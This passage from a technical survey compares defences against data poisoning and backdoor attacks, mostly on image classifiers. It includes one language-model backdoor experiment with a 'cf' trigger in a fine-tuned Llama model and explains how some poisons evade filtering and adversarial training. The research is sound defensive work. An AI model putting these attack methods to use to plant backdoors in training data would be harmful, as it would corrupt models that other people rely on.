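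Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples have longer gradients than clean ones and that the gradients point in different directions. Gradient shaping is their name for any defence that reduces both differences. They tested it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), an algorithm designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. The update is

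$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|} \left[\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

If an example's gradient is longer than the clipping norm $C$, the training program shortens it to length $C$. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise $z$ to the sum, and divides by the number of examples in the batch. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.

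In a batch of 100, 99 clean examples might have gradients of length 0.5 and one poison a gradient of length 8. Clipping with $C = 1$ leaves the clean gradients unchanged and shortens the poison's to length 1, which cuts its contribution to the average from 0.08 to 0.01 without changing its direction. If the batch contains eight such poisons whose gradients all point the same way, together they still contribute 0.08 after clipping, as much as one unclipped poison.

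Noise can help against several poisons, but it also interferes with learning from clean examples. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 after averaging, which is enough to obscure one clipped poison. But each weight receives separate noise, so in a network with a million weights the combined noise has a length of about 10, compared with at most 0.5 from the clean gradients.

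Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against feature collision while retraining models already trained on clean data. In the one-poison test, the attacker could try 100 base images for each chosen input and needed only one to work.

- On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, clipping cut the attack success rate for a simple linear classifier from 46.58% to 9.33%. The classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.
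- On FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, clipping left a small neural network with an attack success rate of 1.33% and cost about 4% of its accuracy.
- On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the attack success rate from 50% to 21% but cost the network almost half of its accuracy. Clipping combined with noise gave about the same success rate for a 15% loss.

Clipping did not stop attackers who could add several poisoned examples. On Purchase-100, the attack succeeded in over 94% of cases at every clipping norm, although it needed an average of 5.43 poisoned examples at the strictest setting and 1.08 at the loosest. Strong noise lowered the attack's success rate against the linear classifier to 7.14%, but the classifier lost three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues blame the fixed noise level, because gradients get shorter as a model learns and the same noise does more damage late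 in training.

The trade-off is similar for networks trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. It reduced attack success from 45% to 2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.95% to 80.71%.

### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

If about 40 of 500 poisons are responsible for the attack's success, the trainer needs to remove only those 40. Yang and colleagues found that these poisons could lie well inside either class or on the boundary, depending on the stage of training. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence therefore removed many clean images and missed most of the effective poisons. The network can easily fit the poisons because they are correctly labelled and only slightly altered. Loss also doesn't measure the direction of a gradient, which is what the attacker has optimised.

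Effective poisons differ from ineffective ones in the direction of their gradients. During training, the gradient of each effective poison moves away from those of its own class and towards $g^*$. Because each poison starts as a different image, these gradients take different paths, and after a few epochs each is far from the gradients of its class and of the other poisons. The gradients of ineffective poisons stay in large clusters within their class.

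EPIC, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks for these isolated gradients with k-medoids clustering. A medoid is an actual data point that represents the points around it. For each class $V_c$, the method chooses a set $S$ of $k_c$ medoids that minimises the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid:

$$\min_{S \subseteq V_c,\; |S| \le k_c} \; \sum_{i \in V_c} \min_{j \in S} \|g_i - g_j\|.$$

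Suppose a class has seven examples whose gradients are single numbers: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5. The best three medoids are 0.1, 1.1 and 5, with a total distance of 0.4. Without a medoid at 5, the total would be at least 4.1. The medoid at 5 represents nothing but itself, so EPIC drops it. The full procedure is:

1. The trainer trains on all the data for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Within each class, the program computes each example's gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which is a cheap stand-in for the full gradient. It then picks medoids greedily, up to 10%, 20% or 30% of the data in total.
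3. It assigns every example to the nearest medoid in its class and permanently drops each medoid that has no other example.
4. Training continues on the rest, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 every few epochs.

With 10% of the data as medoids, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3%, with a clean accuracy of 92.50%. With 30%, the success rate was 0.7% and clean accuracy was 87.05%. EPIC did best when only the last layer was trained, where it cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. It also cut the success rate of Sleeper Agent from 78.54% to 11.55%. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor attack that builds its poisons by gradient matching, so its training images don't visibly contain the trigger.

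Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested EPIC on 20 poisoned datasets for each attack. These results are for perturbation budgets of 8, 16 and 22 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker altered 500 images, and a budget of 8 on Tiny ImageNet, where the attacker altered 250.

| Attack and setting | Success without defence | Success with EPIC | Poisons removed | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
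| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | 95–100% | 0–15% | 427–481 | about 9,200 |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 75–100% | 5–10% | 57–60 | 19,400–20,200 |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | 30% | 30% | 87 | about 40,000 |

In the middle row, EPIC removed about 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poisons, so poisons made up a larger share of what remained. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' account if the 60 removed poisons include nearly all of the effective ones, but Han and colleagues didn't check which ones they were. The attack success rates in that row may also reflect more than the filtering. A simpler filter in the same test, Deep k-NN, removed only about 200 images, yet clean accuracy fell from 94.87% to 89.73% and attack success from 75% to 10%. Removing 200 images can't plausibly lower accuracy by five points, so some other difference between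 the defended and undefended training runs may have weakened the attack.

On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC was no better than random deletion at finding poisoned examples, and accuracy fell by about six points. Yang and colleagues had reported that EPIC cut the attack success rate there from 40% to 0%, but they tested only ten datasets.

Han and colleagues' filter, SAGE, caught an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test of triggerless attacks and removed fewer than 1,000 images. But unlike EPIC, it requires 22 images that an expert has already checked, including two confirmed poisons, to compare with the training images.

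### Mixing images

An optimised poison works because its exact pixels produce a particular gradient. A trainer who changes the pixels can spoil the match without knowing which images are poisoned. Mixup and CutMix, two augmentation methods that people already use to improve accuracy, do this by combining images. Mixup averages them:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

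With $\lambda = 0.5$, an equal blend of an airplane image and a frog image is labeled "50% airplane, 50% frog", and a change of 16 to one of the airplane's pixel values shrinks to 8. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by the area each image covers.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested four-way mixup and MaxUp on CIFAR-10 against the gradient matching attack and an adaptive version of it. Four-way mixup averages four images. MaxUp blacks out random patches in four copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

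| Defence | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| DP-SGD, weak noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The claim of no accuracy trade-off in the paper's title is fair for mixup and CutMix, but neither stops this attack. The two methods that reduced its success rate to 5% lowered accuracy by about five and six points. CutMix resists the adaptive attack better than mixup, probably because the attacker can't know where CutMix will cut, whereas mixup always keeps the whole altered image in fainter form.

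CutMix is much better than mixup at breaking up a small patch. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) stamped a 4 × 4-pixel trigger on correctly labelled images of the target class and averaged the results of 20 runs. When 10% of the class carried the trigger, the attack success rate was 45.6% without a defence, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. When the whole class carried it, the rates were 98.3%, 99.8% and 14.1%.

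Suppose the target class is trucks, and CutMix replaces a quarter of a truck image with part of a deer. If the rectangle covers the trigger, the network trains on a trigger-free image labelled 75% truck and has to learn what trucks look like. This is why clean accuracy with the whole class poisoned rose from 85.0% to 94.2%. Mixup makes the trigger fainter but leaves it in every image that is partly a truck. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) notes that CutMix may also paste a complete trigger into a clean image, although the label then gives the target class only a weight equal to the pasted area's share of the image.

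The same tests included several harder attacks. CutMix lowered the success rate of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack from 65% to 15%, and that of feature collision from 80% to 5%. It was less effective against Convex Polytope, which surrounds the chosen image with poisoned examples and still succeeded half the time.

### Adding noise to the images

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, leave images separate and add noise to the pixels. They found that the loss changes sharply around an effective poison, so even a small disturbance can alter its gradient a great deal. Plain random noise disturbs useful features too. Their method therefore starts with a "friendly" noise pattern $n_i$ for each image, as large as possible without changing the network's prediction:

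$$n_i = \arg\min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i + n)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|n\|_2.$$

The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and the second rewards larger noise. The trainer computes these patterns once, after five epochs, and keeps them for the rest of training. At every later step, it also adds fresh random noise to each image.

Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, combining friendly noise with random noise reduced attack success from 75% to 0% in 20 trials, while clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.52%. The optimised friendly noise may matter less than one would expect from the method's name. Alone, it left a success rate of 10%, whereas uniform random noise alone, at twice the strength used in the combination, gave 0% and an accuracy of 91.61%. Friendly noise did save about two points of accuracy when the random noise was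 Gaussian or took only two values.

Liu and colleagues also compared the main defences, using the version of Friendly Noise with two-valued random noise. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy. A dash means they reported no result for that attack.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% / 93.50% | 83.48% / 91.56% |
| DP-SGD | 5% / 75.70% | 13.14% / 70.00% |
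| Strong augmentation | – | 69.75% / 91.32% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 0% / 90.04% | 23.93% / 89.56% |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | – | 9.10% / 86.21% |
| Friendly Noise | 0% / 91.52% | 21.52% / 89.76% |

Friendly Noise took 37 minutes in the gradient-matching test. Training on simulated poisons was as effective but took four and a half hours.

Adding noise to images works poorly when only the last layer is trained. The Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 35% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92.13% to 79.35%, whereas EPIC nearly eliminated the attack without lowering clean accuracy. Noise may reduce accuracy here because the frozen layers can't adapt to noisy images.

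Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't prepare for every possible random pattern. When they designed Sleeper Agent poisons to counter the defence, attack success rose from 21.52% to about 31%. The margins of error were around nine points, so the test is too small to show whether adapting the attack helps.

### When there are many poisons, or they resemble one another

DP-SGD's protection depends on there being few poisoned examples. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, measured how quickly that protection weakens in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion weights, on 67,349 film-review sentences, some of which contained the nonsense word "cf" as a trigger and had the attacker's chosen label. In DP-SGD, a lower privacy budget means more noise.

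| Poisoned sentences | Success without defence | DP-SGD, budget 8 | DP-SGD, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.93% | 3.60% | 1.96% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.67% | 50.19% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.29% | 98.55% |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points at a budget of 8, much less than in the image tests, and by up to 7.6 points at a budget of 1. Waheed and colleagues explain why the defense weakens as poisoned sentences are added much as the clipping example does. Sixty-seven poisoned sentences are outliers, but 3,367 form a group whose gradients share a direction, and limiting each gradient doesn't limit their combined effect. The formal guarantee fails with even fewer poisoned records. Under the bound they cite, a budget of 1 keeps an attacker from cutting the attack's loss a hundredfold only if the attacker controls fewer than five records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the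 Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves stronger guarantees for the same kind of training.

EPIC can handle many poisons as long as the effective ones are isolated. It isn't suited to ordinary dirty-label backdoors, whose images have similar gradients because they share a trigger and a label. Their medoids would have many neighbours, so EPIC would keep them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make effective poisons cluster. They expect this to be difficult because the poisons would need similar gradients throughout training, but they didn't test it. An attacker who can add images to the dataset might not need to optimise anything, because a near-copy of each effective poison would keep its medoid from being isolated.

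Mixing images and adding noise can work even when poisons aren't rare or isolated, as long as the poisons rely on a pattern that the alteration destroys. CutMix worked against a small patch even when every image of the target class, a tenth of CIFAR-10, contained it. But a trigger spread across the whole image, such as Blend or SIG, would partly survive in whatever remains after the cut. Noise also has limits, since noise too weak to hide an object is unlikely to hide a bright sticker used as a trigger.

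Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list mixup and CutMix among training-time defences and judge most such defences largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoors. CutMix's result against the label-consistent attack is an exception, but Sleeper Agent still achieved 69.75% against strong augmentation, which is consistent with their view.

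## Training on simulated attacks to resist poisoned data

Mixup, CutMix and added noise mostly change the training images at random. In adversarial training, the training program instead searches for the change that most confuses the current network, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted adversarial attack, which the program approximates with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

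The formula was designed for inputs altered at test time. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data before training starts, and the trained model may then misclassify an image that nobody has altered. To defend against this, the trainer can either simulate poisoning instead of test-time attacks, or use ordinary adversarial training and hope that it also disrupts the poison.

### Simulated poison in every batch

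Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, take the first route. In triggerless poisoning, the attacker chooses poison images $x_p$ so that a network trained on them assigns the chosen test image $x^*$ to the target class $t$:

$$\min_{x_p} \; L\big(x^*, t;\, \theta(x_p)\big), \qquad \theta(x_p) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(x_i, y_i;\, \theta).$$

The trainer wants this loss to stay high but knows neither $x^*$ nor $t$. The solution is to draw stand-ins $(x_s, t_s)$ from the training data and defend those:

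$$\max_{\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_s, t_s)}\Big[\min_{x_p} L\big(x_s, t_s;\, \theta(x_p + \Delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the trainer's own change to the training images. Since attacker and trainer are both changing the same images, any algorithm for making poison can also supply the simulation. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so the program approximates it batch by batch. With 128 images in a batch and the recommended split, one step goes as follows:

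1. The program randomly assigns about 96 images to act as poison and 32 to act as chosen test images.
2. It finds the most common label among the 96, say "deer", and makes that the attacker's class for all 32. With random labels, the 32 gradients would largely cancel out.
3. It alters the 96 images by five steps of gradient matching, so that their gradients resemble those of the 32 images labelled as deer.
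4. It updates the weights on all 128 images with their original labels.

Training on the altered images alone would make the network more likely to classify a stand-in frog image as "deer". But the same batch includes the frog image with its correct label, so the network is trained to fit the altered images while still classifying the frog correctly. Five steps of gradient matching are enough because the trainer has the actual network, whereas a real attacker needs about 250 to make poison that works on a network they can't see. The method doesn't require trusted images or any attempt to identify the poison.

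Some of the augmentations in the previous section are special cases of training on simulated attacks. The procedure reduces to mixup if the simulated attacker superimposes a faint copy of the chosen image on the poison, and to CutMix if the attacker pastes in a patch from another image.

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials for most attacks on CIFAR-10. Where possible, the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence. MetaPoison, in the first row, makes poison by simulating several steps of the victim's training. The hidden-trigger attack slightly alters correctly labelled images so that a patch that isn't visible in them later works as a trigger.

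| Attack | Layers trained | No defence | Simulating the same attack | Simulating gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | Last only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

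The last column matters most, because a trainer doesn't know which attack to simulate. Simulating gradient matching worked well against all the other attacks, and in the last three rows it worked better than simulating the real attack. There were so few trials, though, that a ten-point difference between two cells is only two successes.

Defending against gradient matching when training from scratch took 4 hours 14 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary training, and lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32%. The defence also works only when most of each batch acts as poison. When only the last layer was trained, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 90% of the time with a quarter of the batch acting as poison, 70% with half, and 10% with three quarters.

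Two simple filters did better in the same test. One of them, spectral signatures, removes images whose features lie unusually far along the main direction of variation. It stopped the attack completely, with a clean accuracy of 92.09% compared with 88.64% for simulated poisoning, and took nine minutes instead of forty. However, the filters were given the exact number of poisoned images, which a real trainer wouldn't know.

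### Why ordinary adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

The other route is to train against test-time attacks as usual. One might expect a network that ignores small changes to ignore triggers too. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite. They stamped a small sticker on correctly labelled images of the target class and changed nothing else. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. (They give the poisoning rate as 5% of the training examples, but on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, that can only mean 5% of the target class.)

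The effect held for weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. With 1% of the data poisoned, adversarial training raised the normal sticker's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%.

Weng and colleagues explain this by the kind of feature each network uses. A network can recognise airplanes partly by fine textures that predict the class well but that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. Adversarial training makes those textures unreliable, so the network relies more on features that survive the perturbation, such as a bold sticker. The sticker may differ from the pixels it covers by 100 or more on the scale from 0 to 255, so a perturbation limited to 8 can't hide it. This probably also explains why the simple clean-label attack works on adversarially trained networks. Turner and colleagues had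 to make airplanes hard to recognise before a network would learn the trigger, and adversarial training already makes them harder to recognise.

One of their results fits the explanation less well. A trigger that only removes the blue from a small area, which they regard as non-robust, also became more effective, rising from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) makes the narrower claim that robust networks rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

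Adversarial training may also make poisoned data harder for filters to detect. Spectral signatures had a detection rate of 81.6% for dirty-label stickers after ordinary training and 50.1% for clean-label stickers after adversarial training. Since the label type and the training method both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Choosing a perturbation that breaks the trigger

Weng and colleagues mainly tested perturbations that change pixel values. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues (a different team from the developers of ASD) varied both the size and the type of perturbation. They found that the effectiveness of adversarial training against backdoor attacks depends on both.

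For a clean-label patch on CIFAR-10, attack success rose with the pixel budget, as Weng and colleagues had found, and reached 100% at a budget of 12. At 16 it dropped to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training sacrificed much less clean accuracy. In this method, the simulated attacker shifts pixels slightly, which bends the image and badly distorts a patch. With a small spatial budget, attack success was 3.03% and clean accuracy was 84.21%.

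Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image, showed the reverse pattern. Training with a pixel budget of 4 cut its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Either kind of training easily suppressed WaNet. Searching for a bad perturbation also matters. Random bending lowered clean accuracy about as much as spatial training did, but left the patch attack with a success rate of 44.98%.

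A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can use composite adversarial training, which Gao and colleagues propose. It combines a spatial perturbation with a pixel perturbation of at most 2. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut average attack success from 97.24% to 2.44%, with a maximum of 5.48%. The average is close to the roughly 2% expected from a clean network of the same accuracy. But clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and a Blend attack with a random pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

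ABL averaged 61.16% in the same CIFAR-10 comparison, but that figure is weak evidence of how well ABL works. Gao and colleagues set its loss threshold to 0, reporting that this improved detection. A loss is never negative, so this setting makes the first stage ordinary training.

In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues doubled both budgets and replaced a fifth of each adversarial perturbation with random noise to recover some accuracy on clean data. They found that SIG's wave pattern still succeeded more than 10% of the time, and that the hybrid only partly stopped BadNets when 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned.

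The 2022 paper also tried to design an attack against adversarial training, using gradient matching on adversarially trained networks. The attack succeeded at most 48.68% of the time against ordinary training and under 3% of the time against adversarial training with a pixel budget of 8. This was a fairly weak test, since the attack failed more than half the time even with no defence. The paper did not test it on the hybrid.

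### A-ABL: remove the bold triggers, suppress the faint ones

*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) avoids the need for a second perturbation. If ordinary adversarial training fails only on bold triggers, the trainer can first remove the images that contain them. These triggers are easy to find because they resist small perturbations, which is also why adversarial training fails on them.

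Their method, A-ABL, has three stages:

1. The trainer trains a network in the ordinary way for 20 epochs, backdoor included.
2. The program attacks every training image with a pixel budget of 2, in five steps. This is enough to change the network's prediction for most clean images. An airplane label that rests on a bold trigger usually survives. The program scores each attacked image by the sum of its cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy losses, which pushes the two groups further apart, and removes the low-loss group.
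3. A fresh network trains on the remaining images by ordinary adversarial training, with a budget of 8.

Otsu's method sets the cut-off between the groups by picking the threshold that maximises the variance between them. The trainer therefore doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate, unlike with loss-based splits that set aside a fixed half of the data. The attack in stage 2 also helps when there is little poison. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, poisoned and clean images had similar losses during ordinary training, but after the perturbation the clean images' losses were much higher than the poisoned images'.

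The table shows what each stage contributes on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data, except in the label-consistent attack, which poisoned half of the target class. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image. The first column of figures gives the poisoned share of the images kept after stage 2, and the other three give attack success rates.

| Attack | Poison left after stage 2 | Ordinary training on kept images | Adversarial training on all images | A-ABL |
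|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-aware | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blend | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Removal handles the first three attacks almost by itself, and adversarial training handles the last three. Stopping the input-aware attack requires both. About 130 of its poisoned images survived removal, enough to plant the backdoor in ordinary training, but adversarial training could suppress a backdoor planted by so few images. For the attacks with faint triggers, the images kept after removal were as heavily poisoned as the original data.

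Average attack success was 3.00%, compared with 59.19% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 82.90% and robust accuracy 47.15%, against 83.42% and 46.65% for adversarial training alone, so adding the removal step cost very little. The results on the other two datasets were similar:

| Dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00% | 82.90% | 47.15% |
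| GTSRB | 1.29% | 87.99% | 59.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.83% | 41.72% | 21.07% |

Whether A-ABL is worth its loss of clean accuracy depends on the threat. HARVEY, a later method by the same researchers, stopped backdoors slightly better on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But its final network is trained in the ordinary way, and such networks have a robust accuracy of about zero. A-ABL raises robust accuracy to 47% but lowers clean accuracy by nearly 11 points. Even with A-ABL, an attacker with a budget of 8 can get more than half of the test images misclassified, though not necessarily into the target class.

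A-ABL remained effective at lower poisoning rates. At a 20% rate, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, but WaNet succeeded 14.28% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%. The WaNet attacker had changed 60% of the training set, including the warped images that were correctly labelled.

The adversarial stage can also follow a different way of splitting the data. D-ST alone had failed against the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, but when Zhao and Wressnegger adversarially trained a network on the images that D-ST hadn't marked as poisoned, the attack succeeded only 3.65% of the time.

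The experiments didn't include an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker would look for poison that changes class under a budget of 2 in the first network, and so escapes removal, but has a trigger bold enough to survive training with a budget of 8. Cover samples might achieve this by weakening the backdoor in the first network. The input-aware attack, which uses mismatched triggers in a similar way, did best against A-ABL in the main test.

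### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also aims at both threats, but its method, Progressive Unified Defense, starts from a trained model that already has a backdoor. The method relies on the observation that untargeted adversarial examples were spread almost evenly over the wrong classes on a clean CIFAR-10 network, while more than 40% ended up in the backdoor's target class on a backdoored one. On the backdoored network, their features also resembled those of images with the trigger. For a simple linear classifier, Niu and colleagues prove that a large part of the adversarial perturbation points in the direction of the trigger.

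This complements Zhao and Wressnegger's observation that, in a backdoored network, a small change easily pushes an ordinary image into the target class, while an image with a bold trigger is hard to push out of it.

Adversarial examples can stand in for a trigger that the defender has never seen. The defender makes them from a small extra dataset, labels them correctly and fine-tunes the model on them, which weakens the link between trigger-like features and the target class. Fine-tuning on the unaltered images then restores clean accuracy. The defender repeats both steps, averaging the model's weights over successive rounds. As the backdoor fades, the fine-tuning on adversarial examples becomes ordinary adversarial training.

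Weng and colleagues found that this kind of training strengthened backdoors, but their training data still paired the trigger with the target label. Here the extra data is mostly clean, so little of it trains the network to keep responding to the trigger. The data can contain some poison because the defender also searches for it, by comparing the outputs of the original and repaired models and by running a separate filter. The defender then makes the model unlearn the flagged images.

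Niu and colleagues report that Progressive Unified Defense removes backdoors better than leading repair and filtering methods and is competitive with the best defences against adversarial examples. A-ABL is simpler for someone who controls training, because it needs no extra dataset and does not have to remove a backdoor from the final network. Progressive Unified Defense suits someone who has only the trained model. It also works during training, but then it depends on a filter to pick a clean enough sample from the poisoned data.

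### When the real attack differs from the simulated one

Gradient matching worked as a substitute for other attacks probably because they all make small changes across the whole image. Substitutes work less reliably against patches. Geiping and colleagues stamped a 4 × 4-pixel trigger on 5% of CIFAR-10, using either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo. Training with simulated patches of random noise reduced the checkerboard's success rate from 69.89% to 29.77%, but the logo's only from 79.68% to 66.06%. Patches cut from other training images, which amount to CutMix, reduced both to about 26%. Searching for the most harmful patch took six hours and barely helped against either trigger, perhaps because the search is too hard to do well inside a training step.

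No one has shown that any one of these procedures stops every type of attack. A-ABL and the hybrid were not tested against triggerless poisoning. There is some reason for optimism, since ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8 cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 5% in the last-layer test by Geiping and colleagues. But it also reduced clean accuracy to 77.80%, about 11 points below the accuracy with simulated poisoning.

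### Poisoning adversarial training itself

An attacker can also try to undermine the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) change each training image by up to $\varepsilon$ to make it easier to classify correctly. This strengthens the fragile features that adversarial training normally trains a network to ignore.

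Suppose a texture has an average value of +0.1 in airplanes and −0.1 in frogs, and the budget is 0.2. During normal adversarial training, the simulated attacker can push an airplane's value down to −0.1, so the network stops using the texture. If the real attacker has raised the value to +0.3 in the training images, the simulated attacker can only get it down to +0.1, which still indicates "airplane", so the network keeps using the texture. At test time the value is back to +0.1, and an adversarial example can push it down to −0.1, the average for frogs.

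On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 for both sides, robust accuracy fell from 50.63% to 37.61%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so a trainer who checked only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well. Tao and colleagues also tested the network trained on clean data with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and its robust accuracy dropped to 46.99%. The 47% for A-ABL comes from a weaker ten-step attack, so it is probably a few points too high as well.

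Raising the training budget to $2\varepsilon$ is always enough to fix the problem, because the poison and a test-time attack each move the original image by at most $\varepsilon$, so the two altered versions are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. In practice, a budget of 14 restored robust accuracy to 52.92%, with a clean accuracy of 80.00%.

This attack lowers robustness in general rather than sending inputs to a chosen class, although it would make targeted adversarial examples easier to find. The attacker must also control nearly the whole dataset. When Tao and colleagues left 80% of the images clean, robust accuracy was 50.56%, almost the same as with no attack.

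## Adversarial training weighted by source and target class

Ordinary adversarial training treats all wrong classes alike. Its min-max formula penalises mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign no more than mistaking it for another warning sign. Many defenders care about only a few of these errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

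Protecting every class equally is wasteful when an attacker wants only one target class. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to turn one class into another, and only nine of them produce the attacker's target. Uniform training adjusts the same weights to prevent all 90, some of which are much harder to prevent than others. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained a small network uniformly on MNIST. They couldn't rule out an attack that turned a 9 into a 4 for 10% of the 9s, compared with 0.26% of the 1s for an attack that turned a 1 into a 9. They argue that uniform training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent changes that don't matter.

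*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls protection against specific labels "targeted robustness" and describes it as a weaker requirement than robustness against all other labels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much more an attacker must alter an image to reach a chosen class than to reach any wrong class. Without special training, the difference was small, and it shrank as image resolution increased, so a defender who wants a wide margin around one target class has to create it through training. They explain the small difference geometrically, arguing that in a space with very many dimensions, most points lie close to any region that isn't extremely small, including the target class's region. They also found that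 real image classes are more tightly concentrated than such theories assume, so geometry may be only part of the reason.

### The cost matrix

The defender states which errors matter in a cost matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when an attacker turns an input of class $j$ into one that the network assigns to class $k$. Suppose a classifier sorts programs into benign software, adware and ransomware, and the attacker wants malicious programs to pass as benign. The target class is "benign", so the defender fills in that column:

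| True class | Classified as benign | Classified as adware | Classified as ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adware | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ransomware | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Filling in the ransomware row instead would protect a source class by making ransomware hard to disguise as anything else. The entries can also differ in size, so a defender who considers ransomware ten times as harmful as adware could change the last 1 in the "benign" column to 10.

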